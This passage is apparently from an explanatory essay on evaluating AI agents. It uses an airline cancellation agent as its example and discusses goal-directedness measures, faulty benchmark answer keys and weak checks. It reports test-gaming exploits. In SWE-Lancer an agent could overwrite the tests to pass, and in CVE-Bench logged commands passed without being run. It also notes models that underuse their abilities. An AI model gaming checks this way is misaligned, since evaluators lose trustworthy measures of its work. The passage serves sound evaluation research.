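Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two mice. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use the resources and capabilities it has to achieve a given goal, and they measure it as

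goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance its abilities allow − random performance)

On a scale where random behaviour scores 0, suppose model A can reach 10 but reaches only 7, so its goal-directedness is 0.7. Model B can reach 5 and does, so its goal-directedness is 1.0. Model A performs better but is less goal-directed. An airline choosing between them today should probably take A. But if the airline wants to improve the agent it has, goal-directedness is useful to know, because A could gain three points by using the abilities it already has, while B would need new ones.

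The hard part is finding out what a model's abilities allow. Everitt and colleagues chose tasks that break down into smaller ones, tested the model on each smaller task separately, and calculated how well it would do on the full task if it performed each part as well as it had in the separate tests. The tasks involved three to five simulated blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high.

| Task | What the model has to do | Skills tested separately |
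| --- | --- | --- |
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, with the lower tower as high as possible | Listing arrangements, evaluating them, picking the best |
| Plan and execute | Do the same, but also build the towers move by move | The three skills above, and building a specified arrangement |
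| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights in advance | All five skills |

Measurements were noisy, with a typical error of 10% of the block's height, but a model could take any number of them. In the plan-and-execute task, a random action had a 20% chance of replacing the model's chosen action, and an irrelevant Wikipedia passage had a 20% chance of appearing in the reply.

For the two-block tower, Everitt and colleagues took the true block heights from a real run and added errors that the same model had made when it only had to estimate a height. They picked the two blocks that looked tallest with these errors included, and recorded the true height of that tower. They repeated this ten thousand times to calculate how well the model could perform given its measuring ability.

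The formula subtracts random performance because a simple ratio can make partial effort look like nearly full effort. Suppose three blocks are 9, 8 and 6 cm tall. A tower of two blocks picked at random is 15.3 cm tall on average. If a model's measuring ability would give it 16.8 cm on average and it actually gets 16.2 cm, the simple ratio is 96%. The formula gives (16.2 − 15.3) / (16.8 − 15.3), or about 60%.

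Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. No model appeared fully goal-directed on information gathering or the combined task, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that the shortfall might be due to chance. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task.

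In the logs of one combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once. Two of the readings were 10.17 and 10.29 cm, a difference of about a tenth of the typical error. The model wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, but it went ahead without them and built a poor tower. The same model was clearly able to deal with noise, because in an information-gathering run it measured four blocks once each, measured the two tallest three more times, and built the best possible tower.

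The results also show the contrast between models A and B in real models. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was the whole task, but they were no better than the other models at planning and building together, so their goal-directedness scores were lower. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made mistakes on the full task, but about as many as expected from their separate skills, so they scored close to 1.

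One alternative explanation is that models do worse in long conversations whether or not they are trying. Everitt and colleagues checked this with the Gemini models by giving them the small tasks one after another in a single conversation at least as long as the full task. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, so length does not explain most of the shortfall. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers a little, but they remained well below what its abilities allowed. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

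The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which is some evidence that goal-directedness is a stable property of a model. But all four tasks involve stacking blocks, and the study excluded runs that a model failed to finish in a reasonable number of steps. An unfinished run may be a sign that the model wasn't trying, so the exclusions could have raised the scores of the smaller models, which failed to finish more often.

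The method assumes that models try harder on the small tasks than on the full one. If model A makes little effort on the small tasks too, and shows only enough ability to reach 7, its score becomes 7/7 and it looks fully committed. The model must also understand how the small tasks fit together, or poor planning will look like poor effort. Everitt and colleagues found that the models nearly always understood this, although on three of the four tasks some models needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

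A low score also doesn't show whether the model wasn't trying or was pursuing a different goal. Everitt and colleagues measure only how directed a model is towards the goal in its instructions, and they note that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short or finish quickly. A model that stops measuring after one reading might be pursuing the goal of finishing quickly very well. Other agents try to get a high score instead of doing the task.

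The airline could apply the same method to cancellations. Suppose half of the test requests are permitted and half are forbidden, so a coin flip gets 50% right. On separate tests, the agent finds the booking date 98% of the time, applies the rule correctly to a given date 95% of the time, and acts correctly when told the decision 97% of the time. If the errors are independent and any one spoils the result, an agent that fully used these abilities would get 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97, or about 90%, of the requests right. If the agent gets only 70% right in full conversations, its goal-directedness is (70 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 0.5.

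The airline can then check which cases account for the missing 20 points. If the agent skips the look-up with all kinds of customers, it probably isn't trying. If it gets 88% right with calm customers and 52% with customers who plead, approval-seeking explains the gap better. But pleading might also distract the agent and make the rule harder to apply. The airline can test this by showing the agent the same pleading messages and asking only whether the policy permits the cancellation. If the agent correctly says no and then cancels anyway, an inability to apply the rule doesn't explain the failure.

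### Looking inside the agent

An agent may also pursue the right goal but fail because it is mistaken about the situation. If it has recorded Tuesday's booking as today's, a policy-following agent would cancel it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such mistakes by comparing an agent's behaviour with its internal states. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through grids to a goal square, one step at a time, with the whole grid visible as text.

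They first tested behaviour alone, on grids from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares with varying numbers of walls. The share of moves that lay on a shortest path fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% with no extra walls to 67% in full mazes. We would expect this pattern from an agent that is trying and reaching the limits of its ability, and a similar one from an agent that gives up on hard problems.

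Next they changed the grids without changing their difficulty. They reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, swapped its rows and columns, or exchanged the start and the goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on any measure. An agent that did well only because it preferred to go right, and the goal was often on the right, should have done worse on the reflected grids.

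A useless key had more effect on the agent. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Although 97% of all moves were correct, the direction of the wrong ones suggests that something other than the stated goal was influencing the agent. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress from games in its training data. The airline's cancellation tool might influence an agent in a similar way, and the airline could test for this by running the forbidden request with and without the tool.

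Arghal and colleagues studied the agent's picture of the grid by training probes, which are small classifiers that predict some fact from a model's internal activations. For each square, the probe predicted whether it held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing, and was right about 70% of the time. It usually put the agent and the goal in roughly the right place but located walls poorly. Arghal and colleagues then treated the probe's output as the agent's own map and worked out the best moves on it. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on this map. They conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

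This is promising, but the 58% is not strong evidence that the agent was acting on that map. Averaged over the grid sizes, 87% of the agent's moves were right on the real grid and only 83% on the decoded one. So by Dennett's standard, we predict the agent better overall if we assume it sees the grid correctly than if we assume it believes the decoded grid. Arghal and colleagues got a better match by allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this also gives each move more chances to count as correct.

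The experiment also tested whether the agent's behaviour changed when its internal activations were replaced with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The behaviour changed only when the activations in all layers were replaced at once, and only at certain points in the text. Changing a single layer at the places where the probes read the map had no effect, so the experiment did not show that the agent uses the map information present there.

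Other probes found some information about the model's planned route before it wrote any reasoning, though not enough to predict most of its path. They predicted its next step correctly 42% of the time before it reasoned about the move and 66% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Before reasoning, they predicted five steps in a row correctly about 7% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

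### Whether anyone can measure it objectively

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective, because a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, and someone has to choose the model. They support this with a series of difficult cases.

In one example, a mouse is looking for cheese in a grid that has none. Every route is equally good, so a mouse searching for cheese behaves no differently from one wandering at random. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. MacDermott and colleagues give a score of zero whenever a system cannot affect the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then the highest score any behaviour could get, so it does not show that the mouse lacks the goal. They are right, but this is a problem only if zero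 is read as proof that the mouse lacks the goal. MacDermott and colleagues say that their score measures evidence, and the mouse's behaviour in a grid without cheese provides none.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the ability-based measure of Everitt and colleagues could in theory handle cases like these, because it compares an agent only with what it is able to do. The measure does handle limited ability, since a slow mouse can score 1 by doing its best. But when the agent has no influence at all, its best performance is no better than random, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. An evaluator who calculates the denominator first will still see that the task can't measure anything. For example, if the airline's booking tool always returns an error and the agent has no other way to learn the date, an evaluator can't tell from its decisions whether it cares about the 24-hour rule.

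Granularity is harder to deal with. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might not go for the cheese if it could only eat it tomorrow. We can add a condition to any goal that fits the mouse's behaviour and get a slightly different goal that fits equally well. The cliff experiment shows how this can affect a score. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target, the agent headed for the nearest target squares, and a narrower goal of reaching only those squares described its behaviour better than the goal they had given it.

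The airline agent's correct refusal is similarly consistent with "follow the fare policy", "never cancel anything" and "follow the policy unless someone has died". The ability-based measure does not show which goal the agent is pursuing, because the evaluator chooses the goal before calculating the score. If two goals reward the same behaviour on every test, an agent gets the same score for both.

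Dennett's discussion of the thermostat suggests a partial answer. A simple thermostat could just as well control the water level in a tank, so little about it makes temperature its goal. If we add an eye that can see people shivering, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy fuel, fewer other interpretations fit. More than one will always fit in principle, but eventually only one may be plausible in practice. The airline can narrow down its agent's goal in a similar way by testing permitted cancellations, to rule out "never cancel anything", and forbidden ones after a bereavement. It doesn't have to distinguish between goals that would lead to the same behaviour with all its real customers.

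Rajcic and Søgaard's last major case involves two mice that both want the cheese and can watch each other. If the first mouse turns away, the second has to decide whether the first has lost the scent or is bluffing. The first may have anticipated that decision, and so on. This creates a loop in the causal model, so the calculation of MEG no longer works. Methods from game theory can handle some of these cases, but they need further assumptions about what the mice know and whether they cooperate, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

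The ability-based measure avoids some of this because it requires performance figures but no causal diagram of everyone's reasoning. An airline could run all its tests with the same simulated customer and treat that customer as part of the environment, but the result would apply only to customers who behave similarly. Real customers may learn which stories get a refund, and an agent's skill at finding a date and applying a rule is of little use in predicting how well it should do against someone who is adapting to it. Everitt and colleagues' block tasks had no second party, so they provide no evidence about whether the measure works in such cases.

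Rajcic and Søgaard are also sceptical about finding goals inside a model, because different systems can pursue the same goal through different internal mechanisms. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier could not tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. This counts against a universal goal detector. It is less of a problem for Arghal and colleagues, who trained their probes on a single model and asked where it represented a goal they already knew.

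Rajcic and Søgaard do not want to abandon these measures, but they ask researchers to state their assumptions openly and use the measures only where they fit. They would prefer to observe agents in realistic simulations. An airline needs to do that anyway, though it would still have to decide which behaviour in the simulation counts as following the policy. Once it has written down the goal, the skills and the test customers, another evaluator can repeat the measurement and get a similar number. The measurement is objective only in this limited sense, but that is enough to find out whether an agent that breaks the 24-hour rule needs better skills or a different goal.

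The airline adds a second clause to its definition:

> *Before the full test, the airline measures separately whether the agent can find a booking date, apply a stated rule and act on a stated decision. It blames a failure on lack of ability only as far as these results account for it. The test includes permitted and forbidden requests from both calm and insistent customers, so that following the policy leads to different behaviour from pleasing the customer or refusing everyone.*

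## Writing the goal down as a test of success

The airline still needs a test that a program can run. To turn the forbidden cancellation into a test, a test author writes the customer's request, decides from the policy what a good agent would do, records that decision as the gold answer, and writes a check that compares each run with it. The author can lose part of what the airline wants at any of these steps, and the check can't recover it.

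### Deciding what the right answer is

Some answers in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, are wrong even for cases that look easy, like that of a basic-economy ticket bought three days ago under a 24-hour rule. A cleaned version of the test, described on Princeton University's *Benchmark* page, keeps only 26 of the 50 airline tasks. Some of the other 24 have answer keys that cancel flights the policy forbids cancelling. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) lists several of these, in which the customer has none of the reasons the policy accepts, so an agent that correctly refused to cancel would have failed.

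Running the gold actions again doesn't expose this kind of mistake, because the replay cancels the same flight. Somebody has to compare the reference answer with the policy. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) traces errors of this type, which occur in both the program that generates the reference answer and the program that replays it.

Sometimes the policy permits more than one answer. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, examined the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench clause by clause, checking whether each clause covers the scenario, deals with edge cases, combines clearly with other clauses and relies on anything unstated. He then ran three models four times on every task and looked at the failures. Seven of the 50 airline tasks depended on an ambiguous clause. For example, customers may not change a basic-economy flight, but they may upgrade the cabin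 and may change flights in the higher cabins. The policy doesn't specify whether a customer may upgrade in order to make a change. Some agents did this and others refused, but the answer key accepted only one response.

The models succeeded in 37% of runs on the seven tasks and 51% on the rest. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of ambiguity, because Cao searched for affected tasks among those that at least one run had failed, while the rest include tasks that every run passed. Better evidence is that the benchmark's maintainers, working separately from Cao, revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks for τ³-bench, including all seven. But they edited the tasks and did not change the policy, and the upgrade trick is now right in one task and wrong in another.

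Cao recommends adding a sentence to the policy instead, which would also settle future tasks. An airline has even more reason to do this than a benchmark author, since its customers will find the same gap in the policy. The retail policy also had two ambiguities, but they never affected a score because the tools rejected the disputed actions. An airline could protect itself in the same way with a cancellation tool that checks the booking date, but the test would then no longer show whether the agent follows the rule on its own.

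### When the agent should ask

A customer with two reservations writes, "Please cancel my flight." The policy permits cancelling one but not the other. A competent agent asks which flight the customer means, but the person who wrote the test and recorded one correct end state may not have noticed that the request was ambiguous.

Most tests of whether an agent asks about an unclear request are in programming. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) removes information from the bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. It scores separately whether the agent notices the gap, asks a useful question and uses the answer. The models tested had trouble telling complete requests from incomplete ones. *ClarEval* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite clear programming problems so that several solutions become plausible. Comparing each rewrite with the original problem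 shows what the agent ought to ask about.

The airline could give its simulated customer the missing fact and have the customer reveal it only when asked. The airline could then compare end states again, but an agent that guesses between two flights would still be right half the time. To catch an agent that always picks the first flight, the airline could run the task twice, with the customer meaning a different flight each time, and require success in both runs. It also needs to include requests that are already clear, because otherwise an agent that asks every customer a question would get full marks.

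An agent shouldn't get credit for asking the customer something it can look up, such as the booking date. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures how much different types of missing information affect success on programming tasks, which gives an evaluator some basis for deciding which questions are worth asking. Wrong guesses also do more harm in some tasks than in others. The airline agent could cancel somebody's holiday by guessing wrong. In programming, *ICAE-Bench* (2026) points out that earlier tests mostly concern a single function or bug fix, and it has agents build whole projects, where a missing requirement can affect the architecture.

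### What each kind of check gets wrong

Once the author has an answer, a program has to recognise it. The three most common ways of doing this lead to different mistakes. For the unit tests in the table below, the agent's job is to write the code that decides whether a booking is still within its 24 hours.

| Check | What it compares | Wrongly accepts | Wrongly rejects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
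| String match | The agent's words with an expected phrase, such as "24 hours" | "The 24 hours don't matter, I've cancelled it" | "You could have cancelled until Tuesday evening" |
| End-state match | The final database with a recorded one | An agent that never replies | A refusal after which the agent logs a complaint, as the policy allows |
| Unit tests | The output of the agent's code with the expected output, for chosen inputs | Code that goes wrong when the clocks change, if no test covers that night | Correct code in a function whose name differs from the one the tests call |

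Zhu and colleagues looked for such mistakes in existing agent benchmarks. They collected 17 that leading AI companies use or that had won academic awards. They used these, along with earlier reports of faults and their own experience, to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers task validity, outcome validity and reporting. They applied it to ten of the benchmarks, gave a point for each item satisfied, and ran experiments to see how much the faults changed agents' scores. Seven of the ten had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in reporting.

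These counts combine trivial and serious flaws, so the experiments are more useful. In WebArena, where agents answer questions by using websites, one task asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to the airport. The right answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, which add up to 53, and the language model judge accepted it. WebArena's matching rules also ignored irrelevant additions to an answer. Together, the benchmark's faults raised scores by 1.4 to 5.2%.

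KernelBench asks agents to write fast code for graphics processors and tests the code on random inputs, but it varied only the numbers in those inputs, not the shape of the data or its layout in memory. Zhu and colleagues estimate that KernelBench overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. Random inputs can also be useless for testing a particular function. If a function replaces negative numbers with zero and every test input is negative, a program that always returns zero will pass.

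SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive inside the agent's workspace. The password prevented the agent from reading the files but not from overwriting them. An agent could replace the tests with ones that always pass and score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

Faulty checks can lower scores too. Some tasks in OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer use, depended on live websites. Changes to those sites broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the browser section and lowered one leading agent's score by 28 points. In another benchmark, BIRD, one task is to write a database query that finds the country with the smallest population. If two countries tie, one reasonable query returns both and another returns only the first, so a check against a single recorded result rejects a reasonable query.

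Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, in which agents attack vulnerable websites. In one kind of attack, the database pauses if the attacker's guess about its contents is correct, so the delays reveal the contents. The benchmark checked the database's log for the pause command, but the command can appear there without being executed. Agents could therefore pass by putting it anywhere in a query, which raised scores by 32.5 points. Another task was to make the website contact a forbidden server. Agents passed suspiciously often in trial runs, and it turned out that they could contact the server themselves. Blocking this direct access lowered success rates by 10%. Overall, the repair removed 33 points of overestimation.

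In both cases, the check tested for something that normally accompanies a successful attack. The airline would make the same mistake if it treated a booking lookup as proof that the agent had applied the rule.

To catch side effects, authors following the checklist also compare what should have stayed the same. Unit tests rarely do this. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) counted 2,717 unneeded edits in 6,724 patches (proposed changes to code) that resolved the issue they were meant to fix. Tests written by the agents would have blocked the removal of 617 of these edits.

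### Why the silent agent passes

An agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks on τ-bench, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. τ-bench includes impossible requests to test whether agents will turn them down, but as with the forbidden cancellation, an unchanged database is enough to pass. The do-nothing agent passes the same tasks on every attempt, so repeating the runs makes it look reliable. In the retail section, only 6% of tasks had this weakness.

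The test also needs to check the agent's message. Requiring a phrase such as "24 hours" would fail the silent agent, but not one that pastes the whole fare policy into every reply. Zhu and colleagues tried a similar agent, which outputs all the data it can reach, and it passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. The check therefore has to confirm that the message gives the reason that applies to this booking. Because agents can word that reason in many ways, a person or a language model will probably have to read the message.

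The airline can add a second safeguard by testing requests in pairs. In each pair, two customers make the same request, but one booked three days ago and the other an hour ago. The agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly. An agent that always refuses or always cancels then scores zero, and one that decides by coin flip gets a quarter of the pairs right. The airline still needs to check the agent's message, since an agent could otherwise pass by cancelling the second customer's booking and ignoring the first customer.

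Zhu and colleagues also advise benchmark authors to publish the scores of trivial agents, which takes very little effort. Before testing any real product, the airline can run three such agents: one that says nothing, one that refuses every request and one that recites the policy. If any of them passes a task, the airline should find out why before it trusts the score.

### How the coding tests held up

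Success should be easiest to define in programming, because code can be run. In SWE-bench Verified, the agent receives a bug report and the project's code and has to fix the bug. Hidden tests, taken mostly from the developers' own fix, then check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works. OpenAI published the set in 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems and removed those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions.

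The review missed a lot. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported on 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

- 35.5% had tests that demanded particular implementation details. One imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the bug report never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.
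- 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the description didn't ask for. In one case the developers had fixed three bugs at once. The description covered one of them and the tests covered all three.
- 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI selected these 138 problems because a model kept failing them, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole set of 500. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, so at least 16% of the whole set is faulty.

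OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce parts of some problem descriptions or solutions, which must have been in the models' training data. Its own GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the engineers considered almost impossible. One required an `edit_only` parameter that the description doesn't ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the software's release notes. A test with an unfair requirement can therefore favour a model that was trained on the answer.

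OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer inspection. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the whole set). In a separate review, with five engineers on each task, the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall. The faults again included strict tests and missing requirements, as well as misleading descriptions and tests so weak that incomplete fixes passed. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the set, more than twice as often as the AI agents did.

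The 80.3% pass rate looks too high. If the engineers are right that only 65.9% of the tasks are sound, the model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 14.4% of the set. Weak tests could account for up to 9.4 of those points, but at least 5 must come from tasks whose faults should make them harder to pass. The model may have guessed the unstated requirements, or it may have seen the solutions.

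OpenAI carried out both audits, and its own models are scored on these tests, so it has an interest in finding fault with a test when scores stop rising. But it also reported evidence of contamination in its own model and withdrew its own advice. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on the benchmark by the outside research organisation Epoch AI, also labels it "Flawed".

### When developers review the patches

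The audits mainly found tests that reject good work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, looked for tests that accept bad work. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the developers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches, four of which had passed the tests. None of the 15 was ready to be merged into the project.

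One of the four patches still had a fault in its core function. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three broke the project's formatting rules. METR estimated that such patches needed an average of 26 more minutes of work, on tasks that had taken the original developers 1.3 hours. The sample is tiny, and the reviewers did not work on the projects.

A larger study by METR (2026) dealt with both weaknesses. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 patches that AI agents had written for three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had merged years earlier, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each patch. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns 34%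 into 50%. Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests would not have been merged. The models' average score was 24 percentage points lower than with the automatic tests.

The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and revise. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study dates from 2025. Maintainers rejected many patches over style, which the tests were not meant to measure, but they rejected some for failing to fix the bug or for breaking other code.

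An evaluator has to decide whether it is fair to fail an agent over unstated requirements. In its second audit, OpenAI faulted a task for leaving out a requirement only if the agent could not reasonably infer it, which is a reasonable standard. An agent can learn a project's formatting rules by reading the project, but it can't work out that a hidden test will call `get_annotation`. Likewise, the airline could expect its agent to know without being told that it must not lie to customers, but it should not fail the agent for omitting an apology that isn't in its instructions.

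Acceptance by a maintainer is also only a proxy for good code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged contributions by AI agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human contributions to the same projects, though people and agents may have taken on different work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) re-tested 30 merged fixes meant to make software faster and found that only 18 clearly did. Of the 28 that came with tests, 17 had tests that also passed on the old, slow code, so those tests could not show that the fix worked.

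### Stricter and looser tests

A test author who finds that wrong answers are passing will want to add conditions, but each new condition can also fail a correct answer that the author didn't think of. Removing conditions can let more correct answers pass, along with more wrong ones. Here is how three checks might grade the same 100 runs, of which 60 are actually correct.

| Check | Correct runs passed | Wrong runs passed | Score | Runs misjudged |
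| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loose | 58 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 78% | 22 |
| Strict | 40 of 60 | 2 of 40 | 42% | 22 |
| In between | 48 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 60% | 24 |

The third check misjudges the most runs, but its score is exactly right because its errors happen to cancel out. They might not cancel out for another agent, so an evaluator can't judge a check by whether the total looks plausible. Someone needs to read samples of both the passing and the failing runs.

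METR's maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests as well as those that had passed. The failed patches covered 27 bug reports, and the maintainers found only one report for which the tests had rejected acceptable work. OpenAI's figure of 59.4% is much higher, but OpenAI concentrated on problems that a strong model kept failing. METR's count would also miss an unfair test if the patch it rejected was bad for other reasons. With only 27 reports, METR's figure is also imprecise.

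The airline may care about one error more than the other. If it is deciding whether to let an agent handle real reservations, it would probably rather have a test that fails a few good refusals than one that misses a forbidden cancellation. If it is choosing between two vendors, a strict test could favour the vendor whose agent happens to use the expected wording.

Checking something else can sometimes reduce both errors. In the `get_annotation` problem, which comes from the pylint project, the goal was for pylint's diagrams to show the types of variables. A test that examined the finished diagram would accept a function with any name and still catch a patch that didn't work. The task's author could also put the name in the task description, which is easier but reveals part of the solution. Neither remedy helps when code must be readable or a refusal tactful, because no program can check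 these qualities by comparing outputs.

### Letting experts decide

Experts can recognise good work without a complete list of what makes it good. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses this ability to test models from OpenAI and its competitors on work from 44 occupations, such as spreadsheets, slide decks and customer-support conversations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks. Others from the same occupation then ranked unlabelled work by a model and a human professional. They rated 47.6% of the work by Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, as at least as good as the human's.

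The experts noticed things that a test author might not have written down, such as the formatting problems that lost GPT-5 many comparisons. A prompt telling it to check its layouts raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. But the experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time. An automatic grader that OpenAI trained to imitate them agreed with them 66% of the time, though Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider it a full substitute for the experts.

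The method takes a lot of labor. Each comparison took over an hour, and a single model needs 1,980 of them (220 tasks, three attempts per task and three graders per attempt), which is roughly a year of full-time work for one person. OpenAI's first audit describes this kind of grading as resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.

A comparison also shows only which piece of work is better, not whether either succeeded. If two agents both cancel an airline reservation they were forbidden to cancel, a supervisor comparing them will still pick a winner or call a tie. In GDPval, the model gets all the information at the start and answers once, so an agent can't earn credit for asking which flight the customer meant.

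A rubric, a list of criteria that a grader applies one by one, avoids the first of these problems. METR's 2025 study used a simple rubric of five categories, which showed what was wrong with each patch as well as whether anything was wrong. For the airline, the criteria might be that the agent gave the true reason, stayed civil and avoided promising an exception. A grader can apply these criteria to any wording, but a rubric, like a unit test, covers only what its author foresaw. Graders may also disagree about what counts as civil, and someone has to decide how partial credit becomes a score.

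The airline can combine these methods. Comparing databases is easy, so a program can do it after every run. A grader checks the messages against a short rubric. Experienced supervisors read a sample of conversations without a list of criteria, and if they keep objecting to the same thing, the airline adds it to the rubric for the next round of tests. It should not rescore the old runs and present the result as if the criterion had been there from the start.

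The third clause of the airline's definition reads:

> *A run succeeds if the database ends in one of the states that the policy allows, with no other record changed, and the agent has truthfully told the customer what it did. If it refuses, it must also give the reason that applies to this booking. If it cannot tell which reservation the customer means, it must ask before it changes anything. The airline settles ambiguous clauses of the policy before testing, and confirms that agents which stay silent, refuse everything or recite the policy do not pass.*

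## Scoring planning

The airline's definition now specifies how a run must end, but an agent can reach a good ending without planning for it. Suppose a customer booked a Thursday flight an hour ago and wants to fly on Friday instead. The policy lets the agent cancel the old ticket and book a new one. A careful agent books the Friday ticket before cancelling the Thursday one, in case Friday is full, while a careless agent cancels first and then looks for a seat. If Friday has seats, both agents leave the database in the same correct state.

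Planning here means choosing actions based on what they will make possible or impossible later. An evaluator can look for it in the plan the agent writes, in the steps it takes, or in the result.

### Plans, steps and results

The result is the easiest to score, but it depends on luck as well as planning. The careless agent succeeds whenever seats happen to be available on Friday, while the careful agent can fail if the booking system goes down after the first purchase and leaves the customer with two tickets.

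The steps show that the careless agent cancelled too early, but not why the careful agent got the order right. It may have considered that the flight might be full, or it may have learned in training always to buy before cancelling, and in this case both would produce the same steps.

A written plan can supply the reason for an agent's actions, but the agent may not follow it. It could write "buy Friday first" and then cancel Thursday. In *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, a survey of tests for models that handle images as well as text, Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025) favour scoring a model's written reasoning rather than only its answers. That would catch some lucky guesses, but it would also reward agents for writing plausible plans, even if they don't follow them. An evaluator can check whether a plan matters by swapping two of its steps and letting the agent continue.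 If the agent's actions stay the same, either the plan wasn't guiding them or the agent noticed that the steps were out of order.

### Counting the steps

The usual score for navigation combines the result with the length of the route. Lassiter and Bent give the formula, known as SPL (success weighted by path length):

SPL = the average over all runs of S × ℓ / max(p, ℓ)

A successful run's score is the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path the agent took. A failed run scores 0. If 10 steps would have been enough, a successful run of 25 steps scores 10/25 = 0.4, and a successful run of 10 steps scores 1. An average of 0.4 could mean that every run succeeded but took a long detour, or that 40% of runs were perfect and the rest failed, so the evaluator should report the success rate as well.

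The formula works only if the evaluator knows ℓ. If the evaluator believes the shortest path takes 20 steps when it takes 10, a 20-step run gets full marks. A program can compute ℓ for a map, but nobody knows the smallest number of messages needed to rebook a customer, since that depends on what the customer says.

Even a correct ℓ can be an unfair standard. In many navigation tests, the agent starts in a building it has never seen, so it has to explore, but SPL penalizes that exploration just as it would wandering.

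The formula works badly for the forbidden cancellation. The shortest path to the correct database has zero steps, so an agent that looks up the booking scores 0, and for the silent agent the formula becomes 0/0. Suppose the airline sets ℓ to 2 instead, for one look-up and one refusal. An agent that refuses without looking has p = 1, but it still scores 1 because the formula divides by the larger of p and ℓ. The airline would have to make the look-up a condition of success. It could then use path length to measure wasted steps, but it may not care much about them, because checking a date twice does the customer no harm.

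### Comparing plans

Another approach is to compare the agent's steps with a reference plan. Lassiter and Bent report a measure called plan adherence, which is the number of positions where the two lists of steps match, divided by the length of the shorter list. Suppose the reference plan is to look up the booking, find a Friday seat, buy it and cancel the Thursday one. An agent that asks for identification and then does all four steps scores 0, because every step is one place late. An agent that looks up the booking and stops scores 1, because the shorter list has only one step and that step matches.

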